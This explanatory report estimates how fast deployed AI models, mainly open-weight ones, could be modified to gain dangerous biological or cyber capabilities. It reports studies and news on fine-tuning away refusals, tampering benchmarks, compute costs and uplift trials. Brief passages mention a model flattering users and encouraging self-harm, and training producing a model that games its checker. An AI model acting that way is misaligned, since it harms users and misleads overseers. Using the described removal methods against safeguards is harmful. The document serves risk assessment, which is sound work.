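# How quickly deployed AI models could be modified to acquire dangerous capabilities

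## What the estimate is about

Before releasing an advanced AI model, developers often test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by guiding a novice in making a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. The results describe the model at the time of the test, with the prompts and tools the testers used. Afterwards, people train the model further, remove its refusals, connect it to other software and find better prompts. An estimate of how quickly a model could acquire a dangerous capability covers how long such changes would take, how much they would cost and how likely they are.

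### How a model gets its abilities

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, together with a program that runs them. The weights set how strongly each unit in a network of simple computing units acts on the next, and they store whatever the model has learned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers set the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and gives the model a broad base of knowledge. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

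Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on much less data than the original training used. It can work by imitation, in which the developer supplies examples of good answers and training adjusts the weights until the model produces similar ones. It can also work by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Refusal training is fine-tuning that makes a model decline harmful requests. It changes how the model responds to those requests but leaves most of what the model has learned intact.

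Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it, for example, a search engine, or a place to keep notes and a routine for working in steps. Better scaffolding makes the system more capable without changing the model's weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) compares this to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on her tools.

Pre-training is the expensive part of building a model, and anyone who modifies a finished model doesn't have to pay for it. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) bases its argument on this difference in cost.

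### Removing, eliciting and adding

Suppose a tester asks three models to play chess and none plays well. The first declines to play because its developer trained it to, even though its pre-training data included millions of games. Someone would have to remove the refusal to get it to play. The second plays badly when asked in ordinary conversation, but plays well if the user writes out the moves so far like a tournament record. Its skill is a latent capability, one that ordinary prompting does not show, and bringing it out is called elicitation. The third was never trained on the rules or any games, so someone would have to teach it, which is called capability addition.

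Three models can fail a chess test with the same score because one refuses to play, one has ability the test didn't elicit, and one never learned the game. The score is little help in estimating how long each would take to change. Removing the refusal requires no knowledge of chess. Elicitation requires a search for the right prompt, scaffold or bit of fine-tuning, and the person searching may not know whether there is anything to find. Teaching the game requires material (rules, recorded games, perhaps a program that scores practice play) and a way to tell good chess from bad. An evaluator therefore has to find out why a model failed before estimating how long the change would take.

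It can be hard to tell from outside whether fine-tuning taught a model a capability or revived one it already had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little further training on a relevant task can revive the capabilities underneath. If a model starts to play chess well after training on fifty example games, it may have learned from those games, or they may have revived an ability it already had. The distinction matters for the estimate because fifty games will not teach a model to play well if it lacks that underlying ability.

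*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

### What access allows, and what a provider can take back

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one released with its weights, data and code. These levels reduce to three situations for estimating how quickly a model could be modified.

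The first is possession of the weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own or rented machines, make any of the three changes and pass the result on. They can also delete the safety filters that ship with the model, and the developer sees none of this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the public release of weights because nobody can reverse it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working and fixes reach only those who choose to install them.

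*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate how releasing a model's weights limits a developer's ability to withdraw it. After an April 2025 update, outside evaluators found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with more than three million downloads a month.

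Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have the same powers over it, and closed models are on average more capable. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. So even a developer that never publishes its weights has reason to ask what someone who obtained them could do.

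A fine-tuning service is more limited. The customer uploads training examples, the provider trains a separate version of the model on its own machines, and the customer uses that version over the internet without receiving the weights. Such a service can in principle support all three changes, but only with the training methods the provider offers and on data the provider can inspect. Chan and colleagues caution that the filters on such services may be easy to circumvent. But the provider can close the account and withdraw the modified version, leaving the customer with only the answers already received.

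Ordinary use, through a chat window or a programming interface, leaves the weights unchanged, though users can add tools. They can look for prompts that get past a refusal, and they can elicit latent skill with better prompts and scaffolding. They can also supply missing knowledge for the length of a conversation by pasting in a text that contains it. Casper and colleagues report an experiment in which a model with no training in a hazardous field could still answer questions about it when given a text that contained the answers.

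Here the provider keeps most of its control. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list the available corrections: restricting particular users, limiting how often they can use the model, removing features, ruling out certain uses, and shutting the model down. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) urges developers to prepare to withdraw features or whole models quickly. Reuel and colleagues point out that an abrupt shutdown could badly disrupt customers who depend on the model, so providers may act more slowly in practice than they could in principle. Providers also cannot withdraw techniques, so a published scaffold will still be available for use with the next model.

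### The form of a complete estimate

Chan and colleagues stated the problem with two letters. An actor *A* wants to fine-tune a model to achieve *X*, where *X* is a capability or some threshold of it. A usable estimate has to fill in more than that: **an actor with given access, money, data and skill reaches a given capability threshold within a given time with a given probability.** A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy demands stronger safeguards. If *T* is the time the actor turns out to need, the estimate is

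*p* = P(*T* ≤ *t* | access, money, data, skill, threshold).

If everything to the right of the bar is held fixed, *p* can only rise or stay the same as *t* grows. The full answer is a curve of *p* against *t*, and "two weeks" is one point on that curve.

A hypothetical hobbyist has the weights of the model that declines to play chess, $500, a public archive of games and a year of programming experience, and has a 90% chance of getting the model to beat an average club player within a week. If this estimate didn't specify access to the weights, it might also describe a customer of a fine-tuning service whose account the provider closes on the second day. If it didn't specify the budget, the hobbyist could be able to afford one training run or a hundred.

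The archive makes little difference for the model that declines, but the model that never saw the rules depends on it almost entirely, and other subjects have no free archive with millions of worked examples. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how far the need to obtain training data would hold back someone bent on misuse. A team's lack of skill can also mislead readers, who may take its failure as evidence that the model is safe if they do not know that the team was weak.

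Capability thresholds can be as vague as "plays chess", which might mean making legal moves or beating a grandmaster. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody has yet articulated risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. An estimate without a time limit is almost uninformative, at least about refusals, since according to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

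Probability is the part people most often omit, usually by writing "could", which can mean anything from a one-in-fifty chance to near certainty. The probability matters even when it is small for each actor, because *A* in practice stands for a whole class of people. If a hundred of them try independently, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

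### Computing time, calendar time and waiting

"Within a week" can refer to computing time or calendar time. Computing time is how long the chips run, and it can be very short. Casper and colleagues observe that even where a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustment to the weights), running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Calendar time runs from the decision to try until the actor has a model that works, including time spent collecting data, on failed runs, and on testing whether the model has improved. Researchers also measure effort in different units, among them steps, computation and the amount of text used in training, so two published figures may not be comparable.

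The remaining time to estimate is how long it will be before someone publishes a technique that brings the threshold within reach of an actor who cannot get there today. Chan and colleagues give examples of such techniques. Low-rank adaptation, a 2021 method, reduced the number of values to adjust in GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced the year before, by a factor of about 10,000. In 2023 another group combined it with quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, and cut the memory needed for fine-tuning fifteenfold. Prompting also improves. Anderljung and colleagues mention the discovery that models solve problems better when users ask them to reason step by step.

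An actor might be stuck for a year and then finish the modification in an afternoon. An estimate of "an afternoon" would correctly describe the work but greatly underestimate the time until the capability appears. If the model's weights are public, the actor can wait indefinitely, because old copies remain available to try with every new method.

### How the question arose

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the weights on several websites. In March a Stanford group fine-tuned LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model, trying to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Later research suggested that the copy was less capable than ChatGPT, but the low price drew attention. That July, Anderljung and colleagues warned that "post-deployment enhancements",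 such as fine-tuning, prompting and tools, could cause jumps in capability that nobody had accounted for, and argued that regulation should cover such enhancements.

Experiments on safeguards soon followed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and that Zhan and colleagues removed the protections of a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service. Keeping weights private therefore did not solve the problem, although it left the provider able to respond.

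Chan and colleagues wrote during a dispute about openness in AI. Supporters of openness could point to software engineering and cryptography, where there is a strong consensus that it is the best guarantee of security. Chan and colleagues granted that cheap fine-tuning helps independent safety research and speakers of minority languages, and that it might strengthen defenders as well as attackers. They expected the net effect to favour attackers, but conceded that the models of 2023 did not seem helpful for their own example, a chemical attack, and based their case on the next generation of models. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grew.

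Capabilities grew, and Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cited researchers who believe China is closing its gap with the United States by embracing open weights. Testing has been slower to adapt, and Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported results from its own adversarial fine-tuning before releasing the model.

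## Fixing the assumptions: actor, budget and danger threshold

A developer that wants to know how far an adversary could take its model must first decide who the adversary is. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used its in-house training software when it played the attacker, which few real attackers could match. A weaker adversary would have needed longer to reach the same result, and might never have reached it.

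### Who is doing the modifying

Four actors cover most of the range. The sums are illustrative, and real actors fall between the rows.

| Actor | Money | Machine-learning skill | Subject expertise | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with one graphics card | Up to $1,000 | Can follow a published recipe | An undergraduate course at most | Public datasets |
| Skilled small team | $10,000 to $100,000 | Has fine-tuned models at work | Perhaps one graduate in the field | Public data, plus examples the team writes or generates |
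| Funded programme | Millions | Can design its own training tasks | Several recent PhDs | Examples bought from specialists, and its own experiments |
| State | More than the computing could cost | Whole research groups | Its own laboratories | Unpublished and secret records |

The third row follows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Its example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities.

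A hobbyist can probably get the model that refuses to play chess to do so within hours, because other people have published the method, but may never manage to teach a specialised science to a model that knows nothing about it. Extra time helps only with obstacles that more work can remove. Someone who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one can train hundreds of versions of a model without learning which is best.

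This appears as a plateau on the curve of *p* against *t*. The hobbyist's chance of success might be 5% after a month and still 5% after ten years, because she lacks something she has no means of getting. "Never" therefore applies only to a particular actor with particular resources. If she spends four of those years earning a biology degree, she counts as a different actor and needs a new curve.

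A state could probably make any modification that is possible, but it often has the least use for the result. A government with its own weapons laboratories already employs the kind of specialist whose advice the model would imitate. The funded programme is more of a concern, because it can afford the modification and may be missing just one such specialist.

The hobbyist can work at home on a weaker model or rent a machine for a stronger one, so hardware matters less than one might expect. OpenAI gives the size of gpt-oss-120b as 60.8 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), which fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory but not on an ordinary home graphics card. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory.

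An actor's skill is harder to hold fixed than it was a few years ago. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes language model agents that can do some biological design work on their own, which lets a wider range of people use specialised design software. An expert with such an agent can also test far more designs than before. If agents help in the same way with fine-tuning, which is largely programming, an evaluator who defines the hobbyist's skill by what she could program unaided will underestimate her. It would be better to also specify which AI tools she has.

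### Where the calendar time goes

Most of the calendar time goes on things other than computing. A rough formula is

calendar time = access + data and tasks + rounds × (computing + testing).

An actor with a 100-megabit-per-second connection can download the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in about an hour and a half. To modify a closed model, the actor would have to either steal the weights, which might take years or never succeed, or open an account with a fine-tuning service and accept the provider's limits.

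Each kind of training needs different data. Imitation requires examples of good answers, which someone has to write, find or generate with another model. RL requires tasks and a way of scoring attempts. Scoring is often easy in programming, because the checker can run the program to test whether it works. Nobody can check advice about a laboratory procedure that way, so either an expert has to read each answer or someone has to carry out the experiment and wait for the result.

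The number of rounds is usually the least certain quantity. A run may crash, or it may produce a model that does well on the training examples but badly on everything else, or one that has learned a trick for satisfying the checker. Published accounts tend to give the cost of only the successful run, so a reader who doesn't account for earlier attempts will underestimate the cost of the whole project.

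Checking a model's answers against a list of questions with known answers takes minutes, but measuring whether people do better with the model than without it takes months. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. An attacker only wants to know whether the model helps him, so he doesn't need a controlled trial. But he still has to try its advice, and if he lacks expertise, he may not discover the advice was wrong until an experiment fails.

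Suppose a small team needs two days for access and six weeks for data, followed by ten rounds that each take one day of computing and three days of testing. That comes to 84 days. If the team rents ten times as many chips and each computation takes a tenth as long, the total falls by about 11%, to 75 days. Running all ten versions at the same time would cut the total to 48 days, but the team would need enough chips to run them and enough people to test them. It would also have to plan all ten runs in advance, which it can't do if each run depends on what went wrong in the one before.

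An actor with more money can also shorten the data stage by paying specialists to write examples, though one who needs secrecy can't easily advertise for specialists such as virologists. Money does little to shorten experiments or the time a newcomer needs to develop judgement.

### What the computing costs

The computing is the easiest part to put a figure on. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate the total for a training run as

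FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight that training needs for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

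The word "active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token. In gpt-oss-120b, each layer contains 128 blocks, called experts, and uses four of them per token. OpenAI counts 116.8 billion parameters in total, 5.1 billion of them active for any one token.

A fine-tuning run on 300 million tokens, about two thousand long books, requires 6 × 5.1 billion × 300 million, or about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip on which OpenAI trained the model, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about 40% of its advertised peak. At that speed the run takes 23,000 seconds, or 6.4 hours, on one chip.

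Rental prices vary with the supplier and the length of the contract. At an assumed price of $2.50 per H100-hour, the run costs $16, and at $4 it costs about $26. OpenAI needed 2.1 million H100-hours to train the model originally, around 330,000 times as many, which would cost over $5 million at $2.50 an hour.

Sixteen dollars is a lower limit, and the actual cost should be higher, because the formula counts only the active parameters, while the chips' memory has to hold all 116.8 billion. OpenAI made the model fit on one chip by storing most of its weights at 4.25 bits each, which is enough for running it. Ordinary training of every weight needs much more memory, typically about 16 bytes per parameter, because the training software also stores the latest correction to each weight and a record of earlier ones. That comes to almost 1.9 terabytes, which requires 24 such chips, not counting memory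 for the text they are processing. Low-rank adaptation, a 2021 method that trains a small set of added values, avoids most of this extra memory use but restricts how the model can change.

Chips that share a model also lose time exchanging data. If this and other delays cut the effective speed to a quarter, the run takes 25 chip-hours and costs $64. Twenty attempts would cost about $1,300, which is slightly more than the hobbyist in the table can spend but trivial for the actors listed below the hobbyist.

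RL takes more compute for the same amount of training text, because the model has to generate the text first. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-20b averages more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem in one mathematics competition. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, 300 million tokens cover only 15,000 attempts. If the training software makes 16 attempts at each task to compare them, that is enough for one pass through about 940 tasks.

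Generating the attempts adds only a third to the arithmetic, two operations per parameter on top of six, but it often adds much more to the chip time. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step the chip may spend longer fetching weights from memory than calculating with them. If the task involves tools, the chip may also wait while a program runs or a web page loads. The 20,000 tokens may yield only a single score, right or wrong, whereas in imitation training every token of the example supplies a correction. If a task is so hard that all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them under the usual methods, and the actor still has to pay for them.

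At $2.50 an hour, a million dollars buys 400,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are graphics processors, such as the H100). That is enough to run 512 chips for 781 hours, or about 33 days. At $2 an hour the money lasts 41 days, and at $4 it lasts 20. The budget would buy about a fifth of the computing that went into the original model, or more than 60,000 of the idealised six-hour runs. An actor would instead spend a budget of this size on long RL runs, or on many experiments in parallel.

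The 33-day figure also depends on the tasks being ready and all the chips being busy. Renting 512 H100s at this price costs about $31,000 a day even when they are idle, so a team that stops training for a week to look for a fault in its checker wastes over a fifth of its $1 million. The budget therefore includes experienced engineers, even though they do not appear in the formula.

### How developers state a danger threshold

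Developers usually specify an actor in the danger threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI simplified its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links its models' capabilities to safeguards, to two levels. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could introduce unprecedented ones. The framework requires safeguards at both levels.

These general definitions need a version for each field. In the biology and chemistry version, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. The help must go beyond what they could have got from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

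OpenAI has continued to use these levels for newer models. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard of proof than "has shown". An estimate of how soon a modified model would cross a threshold has to specify which standard it uses, because it may take a few days to produce a model in which testers cannot rule out a dangerous capability and much longer to demonstrate that the model has it.

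Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers non-novel weapons. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force since 8 July 2026, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds (for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy it.

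CB-2 concerns novel weapons and a stronger actor. The model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. This means a well-resourced team could use it to get from design to deployment when, with only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic adopted this wording in version 3.3 to replace wording about assisting moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic called the change a clarification.

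Small differences in a threshold's wording can change whether a model crosses it. OpenAI's threshold requires a novice to be able to create a known threat, whereas Anthropic's requires the novice to be able to deploy it too, so the same modified model could cross the first without crossing the second. The date of the tools used for comparison also matters. A model may count as a great help compared with the tools of 2021 even if a dozen free models offer the same help today. An evaluator interested in marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, would compare it with those free models and might reach the opposite conclusion.

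"Meaningful" and "significantly" have no numbers attached, so the evaluator has to set a numerical threshold before measuring. For example, the threshold could be that novices with the model succeed at least twice as often as novices without it.

### From a test score to real help

No responsible evaluator can test these definitions directly, because that would mean asking novices to make a weapon and seeing how many managed it. Evaluators use proxy tests, safer tasks that should call on the same abilities. This splits the estimate in two. If a model has to reach a certain score before it could meet the threshold at all, then

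P(threshold by *t*) = P(score by *t*) × P(threshold, given that score).

If an actor has an 80% chance of getting a model to the score within a month, and a model with that score has a 30% chance of giving the help described in the threshold, the actor has a 24% chance of producing a model that gives this help within a month. Fine-tuning experiments measure only the first probability.

The cheapest proxies are written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reflections by one of the researchers in the field who noted that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Figures in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* suggest that much of this ability gets lost on the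 way to the user. Experts averaged 22% on portions of the test and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, but novices using models scored only 28%. (The novices may have had older models than the ones with the top scores.)

Written answers also don't show whether a model can carry out a task. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on jobs that combine biology with programming, and leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In the same study, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure on a laboratory robot, which assembled pieces of DNA. The benchmark scores exclude refused tasks, which suits an estimate about models modified to remove refusals. Even so, such tests may be tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a test of 100 routine tasks, points out that charts and images chosen for scientific papers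 may lack the ambiguity of everyday results.

Another approach is to compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants, in which GPT-4 brought at most a mild improvement, too small to distinguish from chance, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. That study used newer models but also different tasks, so comparing it with the earlier two doesn't show how much of the gain came from better models. All three studies tested only work done at a desk.

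Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

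Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not significant, but so few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculated that, at the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

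The evidence that models help is stronger in the parts of the trial where more participants succeeded. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Across the procedures, participants with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If "significant" help requires a doubling, the estimate is too low, but the range does not exclude a doubling.

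Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas the people who write test questions already know the field.

How far the trial applies to a modified model depends on the actor. It provides almost no evidence about CB-2, because a team of recent PhDs would notice errors that the undergraduates missed. It also tested the models as they were in mid-2025, without fine-tuning for biology or specialised scaffolding, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as a worst-case estimate. But they supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the stages separately, which made the work easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing.

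*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives some evidence on why the models helped so little. It re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks for a step in the DNA task that needs no manual skill, choosing the right pieces and method. Only 29 participants with models tried a combination and method that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Because only 12 finished the task, the original count made poor bench skills look like the main obstacle. Twelve out of 29 is 41%, about twice the success rate which that count implied.

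Those 29 may have been the more capable participants, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone else up to 41%. Still, newer models can give better advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about current models, at least for this task. Producing the virus was also hard, and better advice about DNA would not remove that difficulty.

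Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. SecureBio published this article and the reanalysis and developed the virology test, so the three sources are not independent.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported more help than Hong and colleagues found. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with the internet alone. AISI also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. However, recovering a virus takes more than writing a feasible procedure, and Transformer's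 quotation of the second finding gives no success rate for novices without a model. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026, and until someone does, the second factor in the estimate will depend heavily on judgement.

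## How fast refusals can be removed

Removing refusals is the quickest of the three changes, and researchers have measured it more often than the other two. Someone with a model's weights can usually do it within minutes or hours, for less than the price of a laptop.

### Why refusal is easy to undo

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves the underlying abilities in its weights. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training often changes little more than the first few tokens of a reply, enough to produce a basic refusal. When the researchers made refusals more likely at the start of replies from a model without safety training, its safety scores rose to about the level of a safety-trained model.

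A little fine-tuning can undo a model's refusal training, and the effect extends well beyond the training examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained models on as few as ten harmful examples, and the models then answered many other kinds of harmful request. Ten examples are too few to have taught the models how to answer all of those requests. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), the same team concluded that fine-tuning had removed the guardrails and exposed behaviour that was already there.

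### What it has cost in practice

Qi and colleagues tested their models on 330 harmful requests, drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo received the worst rating on 1.8% of the requests. After training on ten examples, for which OpenAI charged less than $0.20, it received that rating on 88.8%. For Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, the rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80.3% with 50. Using 100 examples did not raise the rate further.

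The 20 cents covers only the computing, not the time the researchers spent choosing the examples and testing the result.

By 2026 removing refusals required much less skill. In May the Financial Times used freely available software to strip the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions on topics the original had refused to discuss. This was one trial by journalists, who published no refusal rate or test of whether the model had become less capable. Llama 3.3 may also have been an easy case, because FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, had found that the unaltered model was much more likely than related models to answer dangerous questions.

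The head of Alice, the security company that worked with the newspaper on its tests, told NPR that the job used to need a senior data scientist and now needs a $400 laptop (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). His company sells safety testing, so he benefits if the problem looks serious, but the newspaper's trial supports his main point.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, was a much more systematic test. It applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, with 40 trials at different settings for every pairing, over 7,500 in all. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A trial could count as a success only if the model's score on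 a test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed within 10% of its original value.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were also vulnerable. In smaller experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93.

The 21 models are less varied than University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* suggests by describing them as among the most popular open-weight models. Five are copies of a single Llama model to which other researchers had added defences against tampering, and several others are earlier and later training stages of the same model. The published scores are the best of 40 trials, and an attacker might have to run many of them to find the right settings, but all 40 would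 take less than seven hours at ten minutes each.

The defences made little difference. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering the defended model answered only about 18% of the general test correctly, compared with 45% for the undefended original. Another cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack but failed against the full-strength version.

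### Altered models that already exist

Many actors can download a model whose refusals someone else has already removed, so they need only as much time as the download takes.

Nobody knows exactly how many models have had their refusals removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and separated original alterations from copies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched the same site a year earlier with a different method. Journalists have relied on uploaders' labels, as Stokel-Walker (2026) did in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The highest figure comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, and appears in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

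| Source | Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To March 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, among more than 700,000 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 | Original altered models only |
| 10a Labs | Same period | 12,360 | Originals, compressed copies, merged models and harmful datasets |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models altered by one common technique (about 600 in 2024) |
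| The software's maker, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | Over 3,500 | Models made with his software; his own claim |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged as stripped of safeguards |
| CBS News | Late September 2026 | Over 29,000 | Repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards |

The maker's figure of 3,500 covers models made with one piece of software, while 10a Labs' count of 3,471 covers every method over more than two years, so the similarity is a coincidence. 10a Labs' monthly figures suggest that his software accounted for roughly 800 originals by early March. Later uploads, copies, and models whose makers didn't record a method could explain much of the difference between that and his 3,500. He also claims 13 million downloads, and says he removed refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

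10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month before the software appeared in late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the search results and no one checked the sorting, so the total and both monthly figures could be noticeably wrong. But sorting errors are unlikely to explain a near-fourfold rise.

Taking down an original altered model does little to reduce supply, because other users repackage each one 2.4 times on average, usually in compressed form for home computers, and those copies stay up under other accounts. Most people who download them may have no harmful purpose. 10a Labs classed a quarter of 1,643 applications built on altered models as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

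### Whether removal damages ability

An attacker gains little from a model that answers every question but has become much worse at answering them. How much ability a model loses depends on the method and on how carefully someone applies it.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while the altered versions complied with up to 95%. Removing refusals barely changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, which ranged from around 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest.

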